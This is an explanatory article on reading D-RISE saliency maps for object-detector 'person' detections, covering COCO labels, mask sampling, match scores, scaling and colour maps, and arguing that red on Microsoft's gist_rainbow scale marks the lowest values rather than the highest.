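# Reading saliency maps for object detection: what intense warm colours show about a person detection

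## What a person detection is, and what a saliency map adds to it

An object detector is a computer-vision program that finds the objects in an image and names them. It returns a list of detections, each consisting of a rectangle (the box), a class label such as "person" or "tennis racket", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Modern detectors are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's millions of learned numbers why a particular box appeared.

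A saliency map is one attempt to show how much each pixel mattered to a single detection. It gives every pixel a number, and software then paints the numbers over the photograph as colours, often with blue for low and red for high. Someone who sees a skier in red and the skis in blue will tend to conclude that the detector found the person from the person's own pixels. That may well be right, but it depends on how the numbers are calculated, how they are turned into colours, and how closely they track what the detector does, none of which is visible in the picture.

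### What the detector returns

The short list that a user sees is what remains of a much longer one. Most detectors produce a large number of candidate boxes, many of them near-copies of each other. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, write each candidate as a vector with three parts:

d = [L, O, P] = [(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂), O, (p₁, …, p_C)]

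L holds the coordinates of two opposite corners of the box. O is the objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object of any class. P lists the probabilities for each of the C classes the detector knows. Not every detector has all three. YOLOv3, which processes the whole image in a single pass, gives an objectness score, but Petsiuk and colleagues leave O out for Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. The confidence score is usually the highest class probability, multiplied by the objectness score if the detector provides one.

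Two filters then reduce the number of candidates. A confidence threshold removes those with low scores, and non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, which it identifies by how much their boxes overlap. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

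Suppose a detector puts a box 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall around a standing person, and a second box of the same size 20 pixels further to the right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels. Each covers 20,000, so together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000. The IoU is 16,000 / 24,000, or about 0.67. Shifting a box by a fifth of its width therefore lowers the IoU by a third, a larger drop than most people would guess by eye.

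Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats with the most confident box remaining. With a limit of 0.5, it deletes the shifted box above. It keeps a box 60 pixels to the right, around a second person, because the two boxes share 8,000 of the 32,000 pixels they cover together, for an IoU of 0.25. If two people are hugging, their boxes can overlap enough that one is deleted. So when a person is missing from the final list, the network may still have produced a good candidate box that a filter then removed.

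### COCO and its person class

Most of the work on saliency maps for detectors uses COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of photographs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, describe 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects. They chose 91 categories that a four-year-old would recognise and released outlines for 80 of them. A typical COCO detector can detect those 80 classes, which include "person". People make up nearly 270,000 of the 886,000 outlined objects in the 2014 training and validation images, or about three in ten.

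As the "in context" part of the name suggests, Lin and colleagues wanted images that show objects in their surroundings, because context is sometimes the only way to identify a small or half-hidden object. A web search for "dog" returns large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car" and got cluttered everyday scenes. The average COCO image contains 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories, and only 10% of the images have a single category, against more than 60% in the older ImageNet and PASCAL collections. A detector trained on COCO is therefore shown people with skis, rackets and surfboards, and can learn to associate these objects with people.

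Researchers also use COCO's labels to grade detections. Under the standard rule, which Lin and colleagues apply, a detected box is correct when its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5. The shifted box from the example passes, but it would fail at a stricter threshold of 0.7.

The COCO labels used to grade detectors are incomplete. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had annotators recheck COCO's 5,000 validation images, which raised the number of labelled objects by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. A substantial part of that increase comes from splitting up crowds rather than finding missed objects. In dense scenes, COCO's workers had outlined 10 to 15 objects of a category and marked the rest as one "crowd" region, which is left out of grading. In a separate check of 600 images, expert reviewers found that the original labels missed 13.1%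 of the visible objects. An earlier relabelling, *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024), aimed at near-exhaustive labels for the same 80 categories but reached only 40,689 validation objects. Most of the missing objects are small. Of the 16,219 that Penquitt and colleagues list for COCO, 3,182 are at least 40 pixels tall. This matters when reading a saliency map because the context of a person detection, meaning everything in the image outside that person, can include other people whom nobody labelled.

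### Why the box does not show which pixels mattered

Petsiuk and colleagues raise the objection to their own project that a saliency map would be redundant if the box a detector draws around a person already marked the regions important to the detection.

A box consists of four output numbers that give the object's location, but the network can compute them from pixels anywhere in the image. The box may therefore be too small to cover everything the detector used. Petsiuk and colleagues found, for example, that a tap helped the detector locate a sink in one image, although the tap was clearly outside the sink's box.

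The box may also cover much more than the person. A person with outstretched arms and a raised leg needs a big rectangle, and Lin and colleagues show a tight-fitting box in which most of the pixels are not on the object. The pixels that are on the object also don't matter equally to the detector. Petsiuk and colleagues found that the face of a cat was more important to the detector than the body, and for one laptop the map highlighted the Apple logo. The detector's output would not show any of these differences, because in each case it would be a correct box with a correct label.

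### What a saliency map is

A saliency map is made to explain one chosen detection, called the target detection. For an image of h by w pixels, the map is an h by w array of numbers. Each number, called a saliency value, measures how important the corresponding pixel was in leading the detector to the target detection. Different methods define "important" differently, so a map depends on the method as well as on the detector and the target detection.

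Each saliency map explains one detection, so a reader can't interpret a warm patch without knowing which box the map is for. A photograph of a tennis player, for example, yields one map for the "person" detection and another for the "tennis racket" detection, and the same pixel on the racket's handle can have a high value in one and a low value in the other.

The term "saliency map" has a different meaning in research on human vision, where it refers to a map that predicts or records where people look first. Researchers collect the data with eye trackers. A red kite in the corner of a beach photograph would score high on such a map but could score zero on a map for the detection of a swimmer.

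A segmentation mask marks which pixels belong to an object. COCO's outlines are of this kind, and they describe the photograph, so they stay the same whichever detector someone runs on it. A saliency map can change with the detector, can spill over the object's edge, and can leave half the object cold. (The word "mask" on its own usually has another sense in this field: a pattern that hides some parts of an image and leaves the rest visible.)

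A confidence score is one number for the whole detection, and a saliency map does not show that number. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the detector missed a backpack completely. They took the box and class from the backpack's label in the dataset, computed a map with that as the target detection, and the map highlighted the straps. So a map can show strong colour for an object that the detector never reported.

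### The usual reading of a person detection

The reading discussed here appears most plainly in a 2023 Microsoft guide to its Responsible AI dashboard, a set of tools for finding faults in machine-learning models. In *Responsible AI image dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio (preview)*, Microsoft explains that clicking on an image opens a panel with the predicted labels, the true labels and an explanation, which for object detection is a saliency map. The maps come from D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, and Microsoft's documentation lists no other method for explaining object detectors.

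The guide uses a small set of 44 COCO images to examine how much a model's detection of a person depends on the person's own pixels and how much on the objects that tend to appear alongside people. To investigate a person detection, it tells the reader to "look for the more intense warm colors like red and magenta" in the saliency map. It concludes that most of the high-saliency pixels lie on the person, as one would expect for that class, and that the surrounding objects contribute less to the prediction than the person does.

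Two images carry the point. One shows a person on skis, and the guide notes that most of the skis have no high-saliency pixels. The other shows a person playing tennis, and here the picture is less clean: intense colour covers the person and also part of the racket. The guide's argument is that magenta, the most intense colour on its maps, sits on the player rather than on the racket. (Its maps for the skis and the racket as targets in their own right have strong colour on the person.)

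Like Microsoft, Petsiuk and colleagues colour their maps so that importance rises from blue to red. MathWorks' *Explainability in Object Detection for MATLAB, TensorFlow, and PyTorch Models*, a guide to the same method for users of other software, also describes the highlighted areas as those that most affect the prediction.

The guide's second conclusion is that the surrounding objects mattered less than the person. A racket could matter a good deal and still matter less than the player holding it. In everyday use, people easily take the conclusion to mean that weakly coloured objects hardly mattered. They need this stronger claim if they want to know whether the detector would still find the player without the racket.

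Reaching that conclusion from the colours takes five steps. The first four lead from warm colour on the person to reliance on the person, and the fifth infers a lack of reliance where the colour is missing. For the tennis player, the steps are as follows.

1. **This colour means a high value.** The magenta and red pixels on the player have high saliency values, and the pixels in cooler colours have lower ones.
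2. **A high value means that hiding the pixel hurts the match.** D-RISE runs the detector on many randomly masked copies of the photograph. For each copy it computes a match score: how closely the best detection on that copy agrees with the target detection in box, class and objectness. Copies that hide the player's torso, say, get lower match scores than copies that leave it visible.
3. **The estimate is accurate.** The method tries only a limited number of random masks, and the values it gets are close to those it would get from a vastly larger number.
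4. **What hurts under masking is what the detector relies on in the intact image.** The torso matters in the original photograph, where nothing is hidden, as it does in the masked copies.
5. **Weak colour elsewhere means little reliance there.** Where the racket has only weak colour, the "person" detection owes little to it.

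## How the value at each pixel is computed

D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) needs only the detector's output on the masked copies of the photograph. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the procedure in *RISE* (2018) for image classifiers, which label a whole image without locating anything in it. Two years later, Petsiuk and colleagues adapted it to detectors, mainly by scoring each run in a new way.

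### Drawing the masks

Each mask starts as a small grid, 16 by 16 cells for most of the figures in the D-RISE paper. The software makes each cell visible with probability p and hidden otherwise, independently of the other cells. The D-RISE paper uses a p of 0.5, so on average half of the photograph is hidden.

The software then enlarges the grid until it is slightly larger than the image and crops an image-sized piece from it at a random position. On a photograph 480 pixels high and 640 wide, a cell of the 16 by 16 grid corresponds to 30 by 40 pixels. The enlarged grid measures 510 by 680, so the crop can shift by up to 30 pixels vertically and 40 horizontally. The borders between cells therefore fall in different places from one mask to the next. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022), a master's thesis on RISE, shows that without the shift, the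 grid lines appear in the finished saliency map.

Finally, the software multiplies the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. Visible pixels keep their colour and hidden ones turn black, a choice that has side effects.

In the 2018 paper, Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for using a grid instead of hiding single pixels at random. First, slight changes to many separate pixels can drastically change a network's scores, as in an adversarial attack (a deliberate, barely visible alteration that fools a network). Second, there are far too many possible pixel masks to sample well. An image of 480 by 640 pixels has 307,200 pixels and so 2³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ possible masks, while a 4 by 4 grid has only 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

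Implementations differ in how they enlarge the grid. Both papers use bilinear interpolation to make the border between a visible and a hidden cell fade gradually, because a hard border would add an edge that isn't in the photograph. Microsoft's *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.explanations.drise*, part of the package that produces the dashboard's maps, uses nearest-neighbour enlargement, which keeps the borders hard. In a comment beside that line, a programmer warns that the interpolation mode "makes a BIG difference for occlusion maps".

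### Scoring each masked copy

A classifier returns one probability for each class, so RISE can score a masked image by the probability of the class being explained. A detector's candidate boxes move and change when parts of the image are masked, so D-RISE has to find which candidate matches the target detection, and how closely.

Petsiuk and colleagues compare the target detection d_t with a candidate d_j by multiplying three numbers:

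s(d_t, d_j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) × (P_t · P_j) / (‖P_t‖ ‖P_j‖) × O_j

The first is the overlap of the two boxes. The second is the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, which is 1 when the probabilities stand in the same proportions and 0 when the two have no class in common. The third is the candidate's objectness score. (The target's own objectness does not appear because the paper explains only confident detections and sets it to 1. For detectors without an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN, the third factor drops out.)

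Suppose a detector has three classes: person, dog and tennis racket. The target detection has class probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. On one masked copy, the detector produces a box 20 pixels to the right of the original, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 and an objectness of 0.8. As calculated earlier, a shift of that size gives a 100-pixel-wide box an IoU of 0.67. The cosine similarity between the two sets of probabilities is 0.91, so the score is 0.67 × 0.91 × 0.8, or about 0.49.

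The three factors are multiplied because a good match has to be good in every respect. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the product as a logical "AND", since it is low if any factor is low. Suppose another candidate has exactly the right box, but the detector assigns a 90% probability that it contains a dog. Its cosine similarity is 0.11, so its score is 1 × 0.11 × 0.8, or 0.09. Averaging the three factors would have given 0.64, a fairly high score for a box labelled "dog".

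Cosine similarity compares only proportions, so if masking cuts all three probabilities to a third, with the remainder going to "no object here", the similarity is still 1. A detector with an objectness score will usually lower that score in such a case. But for Faster R-CNN, the match score can stay the same while the confidence score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, provided that the list of probabilities leaves out the "no object" class. A D-RISE saliency map therefore shows what affects the match score, which is related to confidence but does not always change with it.

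For each masked copy, the software scores every candidate against the target and keeps the highest result. This is the match score of that copy:

w_i = max_j s(d_t, d_j)

Taking the maximum avoids having to track a box from one copy to the next, but the best match can be a box around somebody else. In the earlier example, the target's neighbour stands 60 pixels to the right, and the neighbour's box has an IoU of 0.25 with the target's. Suppose the match score is 1 whenever the target is visible. When only the neighbour is visible, the best match is the neighbour's box, which scores about 0.25. When both are hidden, the score is 0. If each person is visible half the time, the average match score is 0.625 with the neighbour visible and 0.5 with the neighbour hidden. The neighbour's pixels therefore gain value even if the detector doesn't use them to find the target.

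The result also depends on which candidates are on the list. Petsiuk and colleagues use the detector's proposals from before the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression. MATLAB's D-RISE function, documented in MathWorks' *drise*, removes detections below a default threshold of 0.5, though users can supply a detector function that returns every box. The *Tutorial* page for XAITK-Saliency, an open-source toolkit for saliency maps, sets its detector's threshold at 0.05. If a threshold applies to the masked copies, a candidate that drops just below it is removed from the list, and the match score drops much further than the detector's confidence did.

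Researchers have not settled on one way of scoring. Yamauchi (2026), in *Explaining Object Detectors*, calls the design of an appropriate score an open problem and instead presents a method that works with any score the user supplies.

### From match scores to pixel values

To get the saliency map, the software multiplies each mask by its match score and adds up the results. Each masked copy of the image therefore adds a lot to the pixels it leaves visible if the detector still finds the person well, and almost nothing if the detector fails.

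The sum is an estimate of a simple quantity. In the 2018 paper, Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel λ as the average score over all masks in which that pixel is visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here I is the image, M is a random mask, I ⊙ M is the masked image, and f is the score. M(λ) is 1 if the mask leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it hides it. To calculate this average exactly, one would go through every possible mask m, take only those that show the pixel, and weight each score by how likely the mask is. Multiplying by m(λ) makes the selection, because it turns the contribution of every mask that hides the pixel into 0:

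S(λ) = (1 / P[M(λ) = 1]) × Σ_m f(I ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P[M = m]

There are too many masks to go through, so the software draws N of them at random. The probability that a pixel is visible is p, and D-RISE puts the match score w_i in the place of f:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · p)) × Σ_i w_i · M_i(λ)

The value at each pixel is the weighted sum of the masks, multiplied by a constant. The D-RISE paper leaves out the constant, which is the same for every pixel and so doesn't affect the pattern. When masks have faded borders, M_i(λ), the value of mask i at pixel λ, can lie between 0 and 1, so a half-dimmed pixel gets half of that mask's weight.

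Microsoft's code also subtracts the average match score of all the copies from each copy's score before adding. Without that step, pixels get higher values just for being visible more often. Suppose the average match score is 0.40 and two pixels of empty sky have no effect on the detection. If one happens to be visible in 15 of 25 masks and the other in 10, their plain sums are about 6.0 and 4.0, even though neither pixel matters. After the subtraction, both are close to 0. With thousands of masks, the problem mostly disappears, because every pixel is visible in nearly the same share of them.

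### An example with four cells

A picture with only four cells makes it possible to calculate the values exactly. Let the cells contain a tennis player's upper body (U), the player's legs (L), the racket (R) and the background (B). Each letter is 1 if the cell is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and each cell is visible with probability 0.5. Assume that the match score for the "person" detection is

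0.5U + 0.2L + 0.1R

The background has no effect. With everything visible the score is 0.8, as it would be for a detection whose objectness is 0.8.

When the upper body is visible, it contributes 0.5. The legs are visible in half of those masks and add 0.1 on average, and the racket adds 0.05, for a total of 0.65. The same calculation gives the other averages:

| Cell | Average score when visible | Average score when hidden | Visible average minus overall mean |
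|---|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Legs | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Racket | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Background | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

The overall mean is 0.40, so a background cell, which contributes nothing, still averages 0.40 when visible. That is more than 60% of the upper body's average. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which are proportional to the true contributions of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

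The values in the last column are half as large as the contributions because p, the probability that a cell is visible, is 0.5. In general, each value equals (1 − p) times the difference between the visible and hidden averages. If p were 0.85, the upper body's value would be 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.075, for the same detector and photograph. The size of a saliency value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings. XAITK-Saliency warns users that D-RISE values tend to span a small range.

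A pixel's value can also be negative, which means the average score with that pixel visible is below the overall mean. This happens when hiding an object improves the match, for instance because the object had shifted the box out of place.

### One value for box and class together

The match score combines the position of the box with its label, so the saliency map does not separate the two. A high value at a pixel means that hiding the pixel tends to lower the score, because the position, the label or both match less well.

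Feet are a likely example of a part that affects the box but not the classification. Suppose the detector draws a box 200 pixels tall around a standing person, and hiding the feet makes the box 40 pixels shorter without changing the class probabilities or the objectness. The shorter box lies entirely inside the original and covers 16,000 of its 20,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.8. The match score falls by a fifth, and the feet get a positive value only because they help locate the bottom of the person. The legs' contribution of 0.2 in the four-cell example could arise in the same way.

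Petsiuk and colleagues used this property to examine badly placed boxes. In one image, the detector's box extended too far. They computed one map for that box and another for the correct box, and the difference between the two pointed to an umbrella handle as the cause. Colour on a tennis racket in the map of a "person" detection may have a similar explanation. If the original box extends to include the player's hand, the racket may help to fix the box's right-hand edge without contributing to the label.

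The usual map shows only the product of the scores, so it can't separate these explanations. The masked runs contain the information needed to do so. One could use the same detections to compute a second map from only the overlap of the boxes and a third from only the class probabilities.

### How large the patches are

A mask can't show the importance of anything much smaller than one of its cells. For a 480 by 640 image, Microsoft's code enlarges a 4 by 4 grid to 640 by 800 pixels before cropping, so each cell becomes 160 pixels high and 200 wide. The standing person from the earlier examples is 100 pixels wide. A cell that covers the person's torso will usually also cover whatever the person is holding, so most masks hide both or leave both visible.

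The random shift reduces this limitation but doesn't remove it. A spot of empty background 50 pixels to the side of the torso shares a patch with the torso in about three masks out of four, on average. In the remaining quarter, its visibility is independent of the torso's. Over many masks, the spot gets about three-quarters of the torso's value, although the detector doesn't use it. Large patches alone would therefore be expected to produce a warm halo around a person. On a 16 by 16 grid, the same code produces cells about 32 pixels high and 42 wide, so the background spot and the torso never fall in the same cell.

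Sakowicz notes that small cells also have a drawback, because a single mask is less likely to show an important feature whole. A face that takes up four cells is fully visible in one mask out of 16 when p is 0.5. If the detector needs the whole face to recognise it, the other 15 masks provide little evidence that the face matters. Raising p to 0.85 makes the face fully visible in about half of the masks.

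### How many masks are enough

The exact averages in the four-cell example assume that every mask appears as often as expected, which won't happen in a small random sample. For example, the racket might be visible in 12 of 25 masks, with the upper body visible in 8 of those 12 but only 5 of the other 13. The racket then appears to cause some of the upper body's effect. If the legs are visible in the same proportion of both groups, the average score is 0.53 with the racket visible and 0.29 with it hidden. The difference is 0.24, whereas the true difference is 0.10. If the upper body were instead visible in 4 of the 12 and 8 of the 13, the difference would be −0.04, and the racket would appear to lower the score slightly.

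The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For the racket, the rest of the picture makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.27. Comparing two groups of about N/2 masks gives a standard error of about 2 × 0.27 / √N. This is 0.11 with 25 masks, slightly more than the true difference of 0.10, and 0.008 with 5,000 masks.

The upper body is much easier to measure. Its true difference is 0.50, and with 25 masks its standard error is only 0.04, because the legs and the racket cause little variation. So even a very small sample will almost always show that the upper body matters most, but it can't reliably rank the weak cells. By a normal approximation, the background would rank above the racket in about one map in four. With eight irrelevant background cells instead of one, the highest would typically show a difference of about 0.16, more than the racket's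 true 0.10.

A map made from 25 masks can support the claim that the person mattered a great deal, but it is poor evidence that the racket mattered little, because it could easily have shown the racket as either important or irrelevant.

The person's map and the racket's map are also not fully independent, because D-RISE runs the detector once on each masked copy and uses the results for every detection in the image. If the masks by chance left the racket and the upper body visible together too often, each map exaggerates the importance of the other object. The agreement between the maps could therefore come from the choice of masks.

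To keep the same relative accuracy, the number of masks has to grow in proportion to the number of grid cells. Dividing every cell of the example into k equal parts gives each part 1/k of the original effect, but shrinks the random variation only by a factor of √k. A 16 by 16 grid has 16 times as many cells as a 4 by 4 grid, so it needs 16 times as many masks.

Experience with RISE also suggests that finer grids need more masks. Sakowicz, who worked with image classifiers, reports that 300 masks usually suffice for a coarse grid, whereas a fine one may need thousands or tens of thousands. With fewer than 6 cells per side, his maps settled quickly and were accurate but imprecise. With more than 12, they were noisy unless he used over 10,000 masks. When Petsiuk and colleagues moved from 16 by 16 to 30 by 30 cells for a few figures, the maps had more "speckles". They say they chose their settings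 heuristically, to balance computing time against how the maps looked.

### Default settings, and what the dashboard uses

Published software varies widely in how many masks it draws. In Microsoft's *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.DRISE_runner*, the function that takes an image and saves the finished maps uses 25 masks on a 4 by 4 grid by default. The example call in Microsoft's *Vision Explanation Methods*, the package's introductory page, uses the same settings. The function that does the underlying calculation defaults to a 16 by 16 grid, but the image-to-map function overrides it. According to comments in the code, more masks give better results, and finer grids need more masks.

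The XAITK-Saliency tutorial uses 200 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. *Source code for rise_image*, from DIANNA, another open-source toolkit, sets a default of 1,000 masks on a grid of the same size, but for RISE rather than D-RISE. A MathWorks example with a vehicle detector uses 16,384 masks, also on an 8 by 8 grid, and each cell has a 0.85 probability of being visible. The last column of the table applies each number of masks to the racket in the four-cell example, where the true difference is 0.10.

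| Source of the setting | Masks | Grid | Masks per cell | Standard error for the racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, runner default | 25 | 4 × 4 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| XAITK-Saliency, tutorial | 200 | 8 × 8 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| DIANNA, default | 1,000 | 8 × 8 | 16 | 0.02 |
| Petsiuk and colleagues, most figures | 5,000 | 16 × 16 | 20 | 0.008 |
| MathWorks, example | 16,384 | 8 × 8 | 256 | 0.004 |

The masks-per-cell column gives a fairer comparison between grids. Microsoft's default is the lowest there too, at about one-twelfth of the D-RISE paper's value.

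It is less clear which settings the dashboard uses. In the guide that recommends looking for intense warm colours, Microsoft credits the maps to this package but doesn't give the number of masks or the grid size. Neither setting is among the parameters in Microsoft's *Generate Responsible AI vision insights with YAML and Python (preview)*, the documentation for the component that builds the dashboard. The dashboard probably calls the runner, because the runner's colour scale has magenta at the top, as the guide's maps do. If it uses the runner's defaults, each of the guide's maps comes from 25 masked copies.

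Speed is a plausible reason for such a low default. Petsiuk and colleagues needed about 170 seconds per image to run 5,000 masks through Faster R-CNN on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor, and about 70 seconds with YOLOv3. The dashboard accepts test sets of up to 5,000 images, which would take nearly ten days at 170 seconds each. With 25 masks per image, the same set would take a little over an hour. A long wait is much easier to justify when somebody wants to understand a single image. MathWorks reports 31.7 seconds for its 16,384 masks with YOLO v2, a smaller and older detector.

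Anyone with the software can check whether a map is stable by generating it again with new random masks. If the racket is warm in one map and cold in the next, its colour can't be interpreted yet.

### Better masks

Some researchers have tried to get more information from each masked copy. Sakowicz looked at masks that are wasted because they hide the whole image or none of it. On a 3 by 3 grid with p = 0.1, 38% of the grids hide everything. But with Microsoft's defaults, a 4 by 4 grid and p = 0.5, only about one grid in 33,000 is entirely visible or entirely hidden, so removing those grids would not help.

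He also replaced the square cells with irregular polygons and repeatedly redrew their pattern so that no single layout dominated the map. On ImageNet photographs, combining polygons with guaranteed useful masks modestly improved results in all settings on tests that remove or restore pixels in order of importance and record how the classifier's score changes. On another test, which checks whether the map's highest point lies on the object, the combination helped only when the cells were large. The gains were greater for images with several objects of the same kind. These tests used classifiers, so the gains may not carry over to a match score that includes the position of a box.

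*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) tests different kinds of masks with D-RISE's match score. It introduces D-MFPP, which divides the photograph into segments and hides those instead of squares. In principle this suits the tennis player well, because a mask could hide the racket and leave the hand beside it visible. However, an algorithm has to choose the segments before the detector runs. In the 2018 paper, Petsiuk and colleagues criticised an earlier method, LIME, because its segments may not capture the right regions. The 2024 paper also finds that image dimensions and detector size can significantly affect the quality of the maps, so a number of masks that is enough for one detector may be too few for another.

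*Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) searches for the sub-regions that matter most to a detection instead of averaging over random masks. It reports that this search identifies them more precisely than random masking or methods that use the network's gradients.

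## How values become colours

Whether a warm colour means a high saliency value, as readers usually assume, depends on how the software processes the numbers after D-RISE has scored the masked copies. Microsoft's package subtracts the average match score and rescales each map to run from 0 to 1. It then passes the map to Captum, an open-source library for explaining neural networks, which clips the highest values, assigns each value a colour and lays the colours over the photograph.

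### Stretching each map from 0 to 1

In the four-cell example, subtracting the average left values of 0.25 for the tennis player's upper body, 0.10 for the legs, 0.05 for the racket and 0 for the background. The package then applies min–max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value in the map from every pixel and divides the result by the range:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

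The lowest value is 0 and the highest is 0.25, so the four cells become 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The racket still has a fifth of the upper body's value, but a reader can no longer tell from the scaled numbers that hiding the upper body lowers the match score by 0.5.

Suppose instead that the detector missed the player, and we take the box and class from the dataset's label, as Petsiuk and colleagues did for the backpack. Let the best candidate's match score now be 0.05U + 0.02L + 0.01R, which is only 0.08 even on the intact photograph. Every effect is a tenth of its earlier size, so the values are 0.025, 0.010, 0.005 and 0. Min–max scaling again turns these into 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The saliency map can therefore look exactly the same whether the detector found the player easily or missed it.

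A very robust detection can produce the same picture. If hiding the upper body lowers the match score only from 0.80 to 0.75, and hiding the other cells has a proportionately smaller effect, the upper body still gets the strongest colour. The scaling always sets the highest pixel in the map to 1, however small its effect.

The only exception is a map with the same value everywhere, for example because the match score was 0 on every masked copy. The range is then 0 and the division fails, so Microsoft's code leaves that detection out of its figures. But it doesn't remove the detection from the list it uses to look up labels, so later maps can have the wrong labels.

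Because the code scales each detection separately, the strength of a colour can't be compared between maps. Microsoft's guide fairly compares where the magenta lies in the player's map and the racket's map, but the shared colour doesn't show that the two detections depend on those areas to the same degree.

Comparing two versions of a detector is riskier. Suppose a developer retrains the detector, and the upper body's value falls from 0.25 to 0.10 while the others stay the same. The scaled values go from 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 to 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The racket moves from a fifth of the way up the scale to halfway, although its effect hasn't changed. If the developer was trying to make the detector depend less on rackets, they could easily conclude that it now depends on them more.

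Scaling also hides how many masks went into a map. Microsoft's code adds up the weighted masks without dividing by their number, so the upper body's total would be about 3 with 25 masks and 625 with 5,000. Scaling turns both totals into 1, so the two maps look equally definite.

### Pixels that lower the match score

We can add a fifth cell containing a spectator's arm. The arm tends to pull the detector's box out of place, so the cell has a value of −0.05. The other cells keep their original values, but the scaling now starts from −0.05 instead of 0.

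| Cell | Value before scaling | Scaled, without the arm | Scaled, with the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Legs | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Racket | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Spectator's arm | −0.05 | – | 0 |

The background still has no effect on the detection, but its scaled value is now 0.17. The racket's scaled value has risen from 0.20 to 0.33 because of an unrelated arm.

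Microsoft's code sets Captum to show only positive values, which replaces every negative number with 0. The setting has no effect because the map has no negative numbers left when Captum processes it. Min–max scaling has already raised the arm's negative value to 0 and the background from 0 to 0.17. Applied to the original values, the setting would have changed the arm to 0 and left the background at 0.

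Captum's built-in warning about very small values fails for the same reason. Captum shows the warning when the number it is about to divide the map by is below 0.00001, because the values are then probably all close to 0 and the picture may be misleading. Microsoft's code has already stretched the map by this point, so the warning will almost never appear, however small the original values were.

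A cell can have a negative value by chance, even if it contains nothing that interferes with the detection. With 25 masks, the value of an irrelevant cell has a standard error of about 0.055, half of the 0.11 calculated earlier for the difference between visible and hidden, so a value of −0.05 can easily occur. The scaled value that corresponds to "no effect" will therefore vary from map to map, and nothing in the picture marks it.

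### Clipping and blending

The clipping rule is in Meta's *Source code for captum.attr._utils.visualization*. Captum sorts the pixels from lowest to highest value and adds up the values until it reaches 98% of the map's total. It then divides the whole map by the value of the last pixel added and sets anything above 1 to 1. The clipped pixels supply roughly the last 2% of the total and are usually far fewer than 2% of all pixels.

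A map of 1,000 pixels might have 5 with a value of 1, 500 with 0.5 and the rest with 0, for a total of 255. Captum adds the values from lowest to highest and stops when the sum reaches 98% of the total, or 249.9. The 500 pixels at 0.5 add up to 250, so it stops at the last of them. It then divides every value by 0.5 and caps the results at 1. All 505 pixels therefore get the top colour, although 500 of them have half the effect of the other 5.

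D-RISE maps rarely have such isolated peaks, because each mask cell covers a broad patch. In the four-cell example, if the cells are the same size, the upper body accounts for more than 60% of the total, so clipping changes nothing. If the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, Captum would clip only those above about 0.99. Clipping should therefore make little difference to a typical D-RISE map compared with min–max scaling.

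For the overlay, Captum converts the photograph to shades of grey and draws the colours on top at 50% opacity. The same magenta turns pale pink on a white tennis shirt and dark purple on black shorts, so light and dark shades of one colour don't indicate different saliency values. The overlay also covers the entire image, so pixels at the bottom of the scale get the bottom colour instead of staying grey, which matters a good deal if that colour is vivid.

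### Red can be the lowest value

A colour map assigns a colour to each number from 0 to 1. Saliency maps often use jet, which runs from dark blue through cyan, green and yellow to dark red. The XAITK-Saliency tutorial uses jet, for example, but Microsoft's code uses a colour map called gist_rainbow.

Both colour maps come from Matplotlib, a plotting library for Python. Red is at the bottom of the gist_rainbow scale. Matplotlib's definition file sets the map's colours at eight points: crimson at 0, red at 0.03, yellow at 0.215, green at 0.4, cyan at 0.586, blue at 0.77, magenta at 0.954 and a pinkish magenta at 1. Matplotlib blends neighbouring colours between these points.

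The original four cells would look like this:

| Cell | Scaled value | Colour in jet | Colour in gist_rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 1 | Dark red | Pinkish magenta |
| Legs | 0.4 | Turquoise | Green |
| Racket | 0.2 | Blue | Yellow |
| Background | 0 | Dark blue | Crimson |

Microsoft's guide advises readers to look for "red and magenta". On gist_rainbow, magenta marks the highest values, but red marks the lowest. In the four-cell picture, red would cover the background, which has no effect. With the spectator's arm added, the background would turn amber and red would mark the arm, the only thing in the photograph that made the match worse.

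Warm colours don't reliably indicate high values on this scale either. Red, orange and yellow cover roughly the bottom quarter, while blue, usually considered a cold colour, represents a high value of 0.77. Intensity doesn't distinguish high values from low ones, because every colour in gist_rainbow is fully saturated.

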